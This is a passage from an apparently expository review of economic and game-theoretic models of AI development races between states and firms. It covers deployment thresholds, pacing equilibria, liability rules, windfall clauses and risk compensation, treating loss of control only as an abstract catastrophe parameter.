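| D = 100, 50% chance of alignment | 2 | 102 | 202 |
| D = 10, 25% chance of alignment | 4 | 34 | 64 |

In Tan's race, a state deploys at the preemption threshold because it expects its rival to deploy first if it waits for the system to become more valuable. Making the catastrophe ten times worse leaves this threshold at 2. Halving the chance of alignment doubles the threshold to 4, because a state that loses control gets no prize. The risk of misalignment therefore deters a state only by shrinking the expected prize, and this effect is weak when the prize is large. A state that can win 100 at a cost of 1 will deploy at any risk below 99 percent.

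Tan calls the range between the preemption and survival thresholds the "suicide region". In this region, a state deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects to lose more by following. The region's width (the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold) is 10 in the top row of the table, 100 in the middle row and 30 in the bottom row.

In Tan's model, the region widens as D grows, but a worse catastrophe does not cause any additional deployment. A state would deploy a system worth 50 both when D is 10, for an expected payoff of 19, and when D is 100, for an expected payoff of −26.

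Tan sees this pattern in 2024 and 2025, when the race between the United States and China sped up while researchers warned of extinction. The model can explain this, but so can the simpler possibility that the people in charge did not believe the warnings.

### Whether the rival would deploy anyway

The catastrophe also cancelled out in the one-shot games, but only when the rival was racing. Tan builds the whole model on that case. Tan argues that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the opponent's acceleration is "the default". Tan therefore calculates the follower's payoff by assuming that the rival deploys at once and with the same risk. In Tan's model, safety research reduces p over time, so two states that both waited would face a smaller risk, but Tan leaves the value of waiting to future work.

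A small extension shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a state thinks that if it waits, its rival will deploy anyway with probability q. Otherwise nobody deploys and both states get 0. With S at zero, the state deploys when W exceeds

(I + (1 − q)pD)/(1 − p)

The next table gives this threshold for a 50 percent chance of alignment.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (q) | D = 10 | D = 100 |
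|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 |
| 0% | 12 | 102 |

The cancellation is exact only if the rival is certain to deploy. If waiting had a 10 percent chance of preventing any deployment, the threshold for the larger catastrophe would rise from 2 to 12. When the catastrophe is worse, a smaller chance of preventing deployment is enough to give a state a reason to wait. If D were 1,000, a 1 percent chance would have the same effect.

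Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons depends on the same assumption. In a Cold War standoff, a state that waited could expect to survive, so its payoff from waiting was about zero and the loss from catastrophe did not cancel out. Tan's threshold for a nuclear first strike is (I + pD)/(1 − p), where p is now the chance that the strike fails to destroy the enemy's arsenal. This is the survival threshold with S at zero, so the nuclear figures are those in the bottom row of the table. Tan assumes that a nuclear rival will wait and that an AI rival will not. If a state were certain that enemy missiles were about to launch anyway, much of the loss from nuclear war would cancel out as well.

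Tan does give a reason for treating the rivals differently. A nuclear power holds back because its enemy can retaliate, but a state that has lost the AI race might be unable to. In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* (2026), a version of the argument for a policy audience, Tan describes mutually assured destruction in an AI race as "merely a baseline condition".

Two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doubt that the loser would be so helpless. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, they argue that even a state with a huge lead in AGI could not fully impose its will on a rival that could still retaliate with a devastating nuclear strike. In Tan's terms, S would then be well above zero. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value, the preemption threshold in the example would rise from 2 to 5. The size of the catastrophe would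 still cancel out, but each state would have less reason to fear coming second.

### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan concludes that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs as they are. One proposed remedy is a financial penalty that falls on the leader alone and therefore does not cancel. If the leader must pay K when its system turns out to be misaligned, the preemption threshold with S at zero becomes

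(I + pK)/(1 − p)

When D is 10 and the chance of alignment is 50 percent, a penalty of 10 raises this threshold from 2 to 12, the original survival threshold. A penalty of 20 raises it to 22, the social threshold, so Tan recommends a penalty of 2D.

Nobody could collect the penalty after an extinction, so the leader would have to post the money before deploying, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account. Tan proposes that the leader forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. But the formula applies the penalty only if the system is misaligned. If forfeiture were certain, a penalty of 10 would be enough to reach the social threshold in this example.

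Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. The rule gives a usable figure only for accidents that people would survive, though a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold. A state that expected to dominate the world might also be willing to lose its deposit. The racers in the model are sovereign states, so some authority would have to be able to make them pay.

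Tan's other remedy is to share the prize through a "windfall clause", a commitment by the winner to distribute part of its gains. The preemption threshold reaches the social threshold when the follower's share is

S = pD/(I + 2pD)

In the example, that share is about 45 percent when D is 10 and 49.5 percent when D is 100. At that share the survival threshold is the same too, so neither state would deploy at an expected loss. In RAND's one-shot model, a less generous split could make restraint stable. Tan needs almost equal shares because the rival will deploy anyway, and a state stops caring who deploys only when it gets nearly as much from losing as from winning. The follower would also have to believe that a winner with overwhelming power would keep its promise.

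### When firms can slow down

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, dated September 2026, the month several heads of AI companies called for pacing. In their model, two firms can each set their speed of development anywhere from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that current safety methods can handle, and it advances at a fixed speed, g < 1.

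There is no risk as long as neither firm is above the safety threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) can grow as the more advanced firm moves further above the threshold, while the firm behind adds no risk. If both firms pace, they develop at speed g and stay exactly at the threshold, whereas if both race, they develop at full speed.

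Developing at full speed makes a firm's own profits grow at rate α and its rival's shrink at rate β, with α larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the risk as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety threshold worth the same to the firms as the actual one. They find three ranges:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), mutual racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
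- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, including the two endpoints, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table shows the value of each firm's future profits, per 100 of current profit, if the hazard is the same everywhere above the safety threshold.

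| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40.0 | 41.7 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 40.0 | 34.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 40.0 | 31.3 | Pacing |

At the lower cutoff, the faster profit growth from racing just offsets the risk that a disaster will end those profits. Below it, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they face no dilemma. They race because the only harm they count is the loss of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

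In the middle range, both firms would rather pace, but neither wants to slow down while the other keeps racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm that starts slightly ahead gets 33.96 per 100 of current profit if it paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, compared with 34.48 if it races from the start. As in RAND's repeated game, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. When the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, this threat works if and only if pacing is always worth at least as much to each firm as mutual racing.

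At the upper cutoff, a leader becomes willing to slow down even if its rival never does. By dropping from full speed to g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. The rival gains ground but adds no danger until it passes the leader. A lone pause could also be worthwhile in Roussel and colleagues' model, but in this model it reduces the risk immediately.

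Faster safety research also helps. If the safety threshold advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and unconditional racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. More patient firms may also find pacing easier, because they give more weight to dangers late in a race.

Even in this model, however, high risk may not stop a race once the firms have gone too far past the safety threshold. With a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms above the threshold would pause to let safety research catch up only if that took no longer than about 0.12 units of time. Racing for that long would increase their profits by about 13 percent. If the wait were longer, they would keep racing, because a pause would leave them exposed to disaster for too long and make them give up too much growth.

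*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, considers firms that cannot start again once they have stopped. It assumes that the hazard lasts only while at least one firm is still advancing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the hazard outweighs the gain from going further. A firm can safely stop then because it knows that its rival, left to develop alone, would also want to stop.

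A higher hazard makes firms stop earlier. In one version, the hazard grows exponentially while the gain from further development stays constant. If the hazard doubled every year, making it twice as high at every level of capability would bring the stopping date forward by a year. Here a firm's decision to stop changes what its rival wants to do, unlike in Tan's model, where the follower gains nothing by waiting because the leader is certain to deploy.

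### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies often have more capable systems internally than they have released. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability stays hidden from the rival and creates neither profit nor risk. A firm can therefore cheat on a pacing arrangement for the whole lag before its rival can respond, and by then it has a lasting lead.

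Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the effective hazard is at or above the upper one. If the effective hazard is at or above the lower cutoff but the actual hazard never reaches the upper one, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. In the example above, the maximum is about 0.09 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. It is longer when the danger is greater because the cheater also risks losing more. Mutual racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

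Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by hosting evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study delays in finding out that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, endless racing becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would fall behind during the delay and still be exposed to the danger. In one example, this happens when the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, or 35 if the hazard is twice as high. Equilibria in which both firms stop can still exist with such delays.

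Tan thinks better monitoring could either calm a race or set one off. A state that can confirm its rival is years from AGI has time for more safety research. But if it learns that the rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing, so that states have less to fear from coming second. Fudenberg and Koh find no such rush, because their model has no point at which one firm takes everything.

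### Why the models disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because Tan's main result is about the size of the catastrophe, while Fudenberg and Koh vary its probability. In Tan's model too, a higher probability makes states deploy later, because it shrinks the expected prize. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no separate loss D that could cancel out, because a disaster costs their firms only the profits they would have earned.

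Tan's deeper disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is about what a pause achieves. Tan holds that it achieves nothing, because the rival deploys at the same risk. Fudenberg and Koh argue that a leader that slows down reduces the danger at once, and that its rival may have reason to slow down too.

Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's also differ in what happens to the loser. In Tan's model, the loser gets almost nothing and has no later chance to respond, so nobody can punish a state that breaks an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind loses profits gradually and can still catch up, which makes its threat to race credible.

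Companies that release a new model every few months more closely resemble Fudenberg and Koh's firms, while Tan's assumptions better fit a final sprint towards a system that would decide the race. A race could change from the first kind to the second, but neither model covers that change. Pacing could then become harder to sustain near the end, as restraint does in RAND's repeated game.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast it is moving. Real developers have no agreed measure of how much capability current safety methods can handle. One firm might think it was pacing while its rival thought the first was cheating. A threat to race forever after any departure would then be dangerous, because a misunderstanding could trigger it.

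### Learning from failures

A firm may also wait to see what happens when its rival goes first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can release a product now or test it privately and decide later. A release reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period of harm. Private tests catch only some of the unsafe products. Because AI companies build their systems in similar ways, the two products may share flaws, so one firm's failure is also evidence about the other's product.

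A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later. The next table shows two cases in which the products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60 percent chance that they are unsafe. A safe product earns 100 per period across the whole market, and an unsafe one costs 100 in liability.

| One firm's expected profit | First mover keeps 60% of the market, tests catch 70% of unsafe products | First mover keeps 90% of the market, tests catch 90% of unsafe products |
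|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 10 | 10 |
| It releases now and its rival waits | 4 | 16 |
| It waits and its rival releases now | 16 | 4 |
| Both wait | 4.7 | 14.3 |

When the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market, each firm prefers to wait whatever its rival does. Each would like the other to run the experiment and bear the liability, so both wait and expect a payoff of 4.7, although each would have expected 10 if both had released now. When the first mover keeps 90 percent, each firm releases now whatever its rival does. Each then expects 10, although each would have expected 14.3 if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

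Better testing can change the game so that neither firm wants to release first, though each still prefers to release if it expects the other to. This happens, for example, if the first mover keeps 90 percent and tests catch 95 percent of unsafe products, which makes mutual waiting worth 17.1. Choi and colleagues describe the resulting race as driven by fear of missing out.

As the risk rises, the problem changes from reckless release to excessive waiting, and then disappears. With equal weight on both periods and a first mover that keeps 80 percent of the market, a race to the bottom can occur at risks between 50 and about 62 percent. Between about 62 and 73 percent, the firms may release less than would be best for their joint profits. Above that, neither releases in the first period, and neither would if they coordinated. Even when waiting lowers the firms' joint profits, society does best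 if both firms wait, provided the harm to society is large enough and the later period does not count for much more than the earlier one.

Choi and colleagues also recommend liability, but their rule differs from Tan's. A firm ignores some of the harm it causes, but it also doesn't capture all the benefit to consumers. To balance the two, they set liability at the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is consumers' benefit per unit of the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, liability should be half the total harm. This rule aligns a firm's incentives with society's when the firm has no competitor. With two firms, the advantage of going first can still cause a race. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest policies that weaken that advantage, such as support for open-weight models, and direct regulation where those are not enough.

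This learning is possible only if firms can withdraw the product. A firm can wait and learn from the failure of a rival's chatbot, but no firm can learn from a loss of control that destroys it too. The model is therefore most useful for studying smaller failures that come before such a catastrophe.

Tan predicts that such a failure would not decisively affect the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by introducing liability or prize-sharing. Tan's examples of such a failure are an AI trading agent that sets off a financial collapse and a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. Many people hope that a disaster like these would act as a warning shot and bring rivals together, but although states would raise their estimates of D, D cancels out. Tan adds that states that trusted their own safety work more than their rival's might even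 speed up.

This prediction assumes that people learn from a disaster only how bad a catastrophe could be. They could also learn that misalignment is more likely than they had thought, as happens after a rival's failed release in Choi and colleagues' model. In Tan's example, deploying costs 1 and the preemption threshold at a 50 percent risk is 2, so a state would deploy a system worth 3. If a disaster convinced both states that the risk was 75 percent, the threshold would rise to 4, and they would hold off until the system's value reached 4 or safety research brought the risk down to two thirds. A disaster could therefore delay deployment even on Tan's assumptions, but if the system's value were doubling every year, the delay would be only about five months.

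## Models in which racers choose how careful to be

A company that cannot stop a race still decides how thoroughly to test its system and how tightly to restrict it. If it fears losing control of the system, it may give up some speed for safety. Models of this choice suggest that fear of catastrophe makes racers more careful, but competition can undo most of the effect when a small advantage is enough to win.

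### Winning by cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that several teams are racing to build the first powerful AI and that one of them will succeed. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise works as intended.

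A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The discount enters this model through enmity, e = (W − L)/(W + D), where W is the value of the prize, L is the value of losing and D is the harm from the shared catastrophe. If W is 100, L is 0 and D is 900, enmity is only 0.1. A worse catastrophe lowers enmity because the difference between winning and losing matters less by comparison.

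Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leading team is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The second team therefore gives up if s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, the highest safety level at which it won't be overtaken. With a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 10 percent when enmity is 1, 20 percent when it is 0.5, and 100 percent when it is 0.1.

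Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. With n teams, the safety levels are as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses c/(en − e + 1).
- If everyone knows every capability, the winner chooses Δ/e.

The next table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from these formulas with μ set to 1. At that value, going from no precautions to total safety sets a team back by as much as the largest possible gap in capability between teams.

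| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 22% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, so in this model the discount does make teams more careful. The effect is smallest when each team knows only its own capability. A weak team then knows that it will rarely win, because it can beat only even weaker teams. Its precautions therefore rarely matter, and it drops most of them even when its enmity toward its rivals is low.

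Additional teams usually increase the danger, except when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. When e is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. A higher μ always reduces the risk, because skimping on safety then helps a team less. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability.

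In this model, a catastrophe is never worse for a team than victory by a complete enemy, however many people the catastrophe kills. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore loses no more from a disaster than from a rival's victory, and it discounts the value of winning only for the chance of losing the prize. Somebody who thinks that domination by a rival would be terrible and extinction ten times worse has to be given a low enmity, even if they hate the rival.

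*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* shows how weak the discount is when a racer has only its winnings to lose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development is faster, and the company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game, gives its expected length as nine rounds. A winner that cut corners may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, but the setback does not hurt the loser. If p is the risk of a setback for a company that always chooses unsafe development, one company's expected payoffs are:

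| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

If companies must choose one of these two strategies, mutual safety is stable only when p is above about 51.5 percent. Unsafe development remains the best reply to an unsafe rival until p exceeds about 92 percent. In the LessWrong post's model, a pause is stable at a risk of just 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as the prize is good.

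### Sharing the prize to lower enmity

A windfall clause, one of Tan's remedies, could also make racers more careful, because they would lose less if a rival won. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Each firm pledges a fraction of the prize to good causes, which all the firms value to some extent.

Suppose two firms have an enmity of 0.5 and one leads by 0.2, so the winner's safety level is 40 percent. Suppose also that the firms regard donating the whole prize as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. A pledge to donate about 71 percent of the prize then lowers their effective enmity to 0.2, which allows the winner to be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71, even though it gives away most of its prize, and the loser's rises from 0.20 to 0.57.

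Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from signing the pledge when the race is most dangerous. They suggest that the pledge should bind only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up part of the prize while its rivals keep racing for all of it. As with Tan's proposal, the pledge would work only if the firms trusted the winner to pay.

### When it pays to give up some safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that is certain to lose can become certain to win by cutting safety very slightly, if everyone knows the scores. Real competitors rarely know that a small change will decide the race. In *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post from 2018, a team's chance of winning instead rises smoothly as it moves resources from safety to capabilities.

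Let f be the team's chance of winning, s₁ the chance that its own system would be safe and s₂ the chance that its rival's would be. A disaster is worth 0, the team's own safe victory is worth a and the rival's is worth b. The team's expected payoff is then

f × a × s₁ + (1 − f) × b × s₂

A small shift of resources from safety to capabilities raises f and lowers s₁. It increases the expected payoff only if

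(percentage fall in s₁)/(percentage rise in f) < 1 − (b × s₂)/(a × s₁)

The right-hand side is the loss the team expects if the rival wins, as a fraction of the value the team expects if it wins. It depends on both how strongly the team prefers its own victory and how safe it thinks the rival is.

Suppose a team has a 50 percent chance of winning, and its system would have an 80 percent chance of being safe. By cutting some tests, the team could raise its chance of winning to 52 percent, a proportional gain of 4 percent. The system's chance of being safe would fall to 79 percent, a proportional loss of 1.25 percent. The left-hand side is 1.25/4, or about 0.31. The table gives the right-hand side for different rivals and the team's best decision against each.

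| Value of the rival's safe victory, relative to the team's own | Rival's system 40% likely to be safe | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.55, cut tests | 0.10, keep tests | −0.07, keep tests |
| 50% | 0.75, cut tests | 0.50, cut tests | 0.41, cut tests |
| 0% | 1, cut tests | 1, cut tests | 1, cut tests |

In the top row, enmity is 0.1, which means that if defeat is worth zero, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as the prize is good. Against an equally careful rival, a team with those values keeps its tests, because the cut would lower its expected payoff from 0.76 to 0.756. Against a rival whose system is only 40 percent likely to be safe, the same cut raises its expected payoff from 0.58 to about 0.584. The team fears a catastrophe as much as before, but it now sees winning as the best way to prevent one.

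A team can have reason to trade safety for speed even if it does not care who wins. In one post's example, which a reader corrected, a careful team is behind a reckless rival and can make this trade at a constant rate until the two are alike. The team should move resources from safety to capabilities if its chance of winning is below 25 percent, however reckless the rival is. If two companies each believed they were the careful one, this reasoning could lead both to cut corners.

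Another reader questioned modeling the race as a single final contest. The reader wrote that financial incentives are mostly short-term, so the race is more like a game with hundreds of rounds. In each round, players gain resources and power in proportion to their total investment in capabilities. A rule based only on the final prize and the final catastrophe would leave out the pressure to invest in every round.

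### The least fearful competitor

A losing company's system might also cause a catastrophe. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models players who each develop a version of the same technology and decide how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

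Every player ends up with the same restrictions. If one company is stricter than its rival, its extra restrictions don't improve safety, because the rival's system already exposes both companies to the greater risk. The stricter company can loosen its restrictions to match and improve its chance of winning without putting itself in more danger. This holds even if it fears catastrophe far more than its rival does.

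The players stop at a given level of risk only if none of them wants to go further. The player most eager to win, relative to its fear of catastrophe, has the strongest reason to go further, so its preferences set the level for everyone. In this model, a government that persuaded one company to take the danger seriously would achieve nothing if that company's rival remained more reckless.

Polborn sets the catastrophe at −1, defeat at 0 and victory at π, so a π of 0.1 means that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. The parameter α measures how decisive a stronger technology is. If the risk rises in proportion to looseness, the lowest risk that two players can sustain is

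απ/(απ + 4 + 2π)

The table shows this risk for the more reckless player's view of the catastrophe, on the assumption that a technology without restrictions would be even more dangerous.

| α | Chance that a technology 10 percent stronger wins | Catastrophe 10 times as bad as victory is good | Catastrophe 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 95% | 41.7% | 6.9% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 87.7% | 42.7% |

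In each row, players who fear catastrophe more are more careful. But their fear has to grow roughly as fast as the value of a small technical lead to keep the risk from rising. Players who consider a catastrophe 100 times as bad as victory is good still accept a risk of about 43 percent when a lead of 1 percent wins 95 percent of the time. If winning has any positive value, all players abandon restrictions once a small lead is decisive enough.

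These figures are also the best case. Everyone being as reckless as possible is always a stable outcome, because no player can reduce the risk by being careful alone. Polborn notes that players could avoid this outcome by moving in turn, but each would have to see what the others had done before choosing its own restrictions.

Polborn's most unexpected finding is that two players are worse than three or more, as long as no player values victory more than it fears catastrophe. With more rivals, being slightly less careful is less likely to win a player the race, while a catastrophe would be just as bad. When α is 3 and a catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good, five players can sustain a risk of about 5 percent, compared with 7 percent for two.

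### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Polborn reached a different conclusion about the effect of the number of competitors in later work with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda. In Polborn's own model, the only drawback of restrictions is reduced competitive strength. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead assume that each firm must divide scarce resources between safety and reaching AGI sooner. Dividing the same industry resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

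This explains why, above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. With few firms, enough money goes to safety to keep that value positive, but additional firms raise the risk until the value turns negative. The firms keep racing because staying out would not protect them, just as it would not protect Tan's states. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago public policy school's account of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

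Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on which side of the critical number the market is on. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer by giving developers room to work on safety as well as capability, so limits on computing power could backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to move slowly, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private firms.

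Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous thus depends on what competition changes. Polborn's result relies on ten systems being as risky as one if the loosest restrictions are the same. If each system could escape control independently, more developers would add danger even if nobody's incentives changed. The later model is therefore a better guide to a market in which many companies train their own systems.

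Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the recklessness comes from competition for the prize. In the model, three laboratories race through a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, while safety research gets 5 percent. A catastrophe would destroy what all three stand to gain.

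| | Racing | Common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 69 months |
| Risk of catastrophe | 75% | 4.1% |

The columns differ because each laboratory wants to beat the others and because each bears only part of the harm that its speed may cause. If competition for the prize is eliminated first, that step closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk. Eliminating it second closes less, and averaging over the two orders, Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap to competition. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent.

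These figures depend on the pace Gan assumes. At full speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Without a contest, a laboratory that ignored the harm to its rivals would accept a month's delay in return for a reduction of only 0.75 points. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that laboratories in the model still devote half their computing power to capability research. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce that pace, but it is not evidence that the contest is that strong. The 75 percent risk is also a judgment, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

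In Gan's model, extra safety work reduces risk much less than slowing down does. Requiring every laboratory to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety would lower the risk under racing only from 75 to 53.6 percent. One laboratory adopting the slower pace alone would also achieve much less than a common rule to slow down, because its rivals would slow down only partly. Gan is therefore less hopeful about individual commitments than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are.

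If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, however, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. Gan acknowledges that real openness falls short of this, since laboratories publish late, keep some work private and cannot stop foreign rivals from using what they publish. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information is consistent with this result because the teams in their model learn how capable the others are but do not gain the others' abilities, so a close rival is still a reason to cut corners.

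### When safer technology intensifies the race

Lowering the risk of losing control has helped in the cases so far, but it can also lead racers to build systems they were holding back on because of that risk. Suppose a state with no rival is considering a system that would bring a gain of 100 if it stays under control and a loss of 900 if it doesn't. At a 12 percent risk of losing control, building has an expected value of −20, so the state does not build. If researchers lower the risk to 8 percent, the expected value becomes 20, so the state builds, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 8 percent.

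Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study this effect, which they call risk compensation, in a race between two states. Each state gradually learns more about a new technology. At any time it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that waits long enough will master the technology and can then win without risk, but its rival may win first. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity measures how bad defeat is compared with a disaster.

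In one example, defeat is 30 percent as bad as a disaster and one state starts ahead. If a state deploys a version one step less powerful than the best it knows how to build, the risk of disaster is 5 percent. The table shows what happens as the most powerful version becomes safer. The last column gives the total risk over the race, calculated from the example's parameters.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
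|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version. | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most powerful version they have. | 17% |

Lowering the risk of a single deployment from 22 to 16 percent thus makes a disaster four times as likely. Further improvements reduce the danger, since the states cannot become any less careful. But even if the most powerful version became as safe as the weaker one, the total risk would be about 5 percent, still slightly higher than at the start.

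According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safety improvements when competitors are not already deploying the riskiest versions of a technology. If they are, making the technology safer reduces risk. For two evenly matched states, Stafford and colleagues prove that a reversal can occur if the weaker version is safe enough and its chance of winning is neither too low nor too high. Their calculations suggest that it also occurs when one state is ahead. Where several equilibria are possible, they always compare the safest ones, so states that failed to coordinate on restraint might have less caution to give up when the technology becomes safer.

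Safety improvements are more likely to help bitter rivals, because they deploy dangerous technology at levels of risk that would deter milder ones. States that fear catastrophe much more than defeat are more likely to be holding back, so a modest improvement can do more harm. Even so, lower enmity never increases the total risk in this model. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety findings until they can reduce the risk substantially, or concentrate on making a weaker version of the technology safe enough for states to prefer it.

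They also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the lagging state's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, that state may gamble on deploying at once. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, and the shared risk would fall. With moderate enmity or a much weaker laggard, the laggard instead waits while it is behind, and the danger grows as it catches up.

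## What changes when rivals know each other's view of the risk

Two governments that both fear losing control of a superintelligence can still race if each doubts that the other will hold back. Most of the models so far leave out this doubt. They assume that rivals agree about the risk and know that they agree, but real rivals have to guess what the other side believes.

### How much trust a pause requires

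In the LessWrong post's game, a mutual pause is stable once p exceeds W/(W + D), which is 10 percent if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as the prize is good. This threshold applies to a side that is certain its rival will pause. Suppose instead that a side thinks its rival will pause with probability t.

The post values losing at −W and gives each side even odds if both build. Building therefore improves a side's prospects in the race by (1 − p)W whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, the side gains a chance at the prize, and if the rival builds, it avoids the equally large cost of staying out. Building adds the expected catastrophe, pD, only if the rival would otherwise have paused, because a rival that builds creates that danger anyway. Pausing is better when t × pD is greater than (1 − p)W, or

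t > (1 − p)W/(pD)

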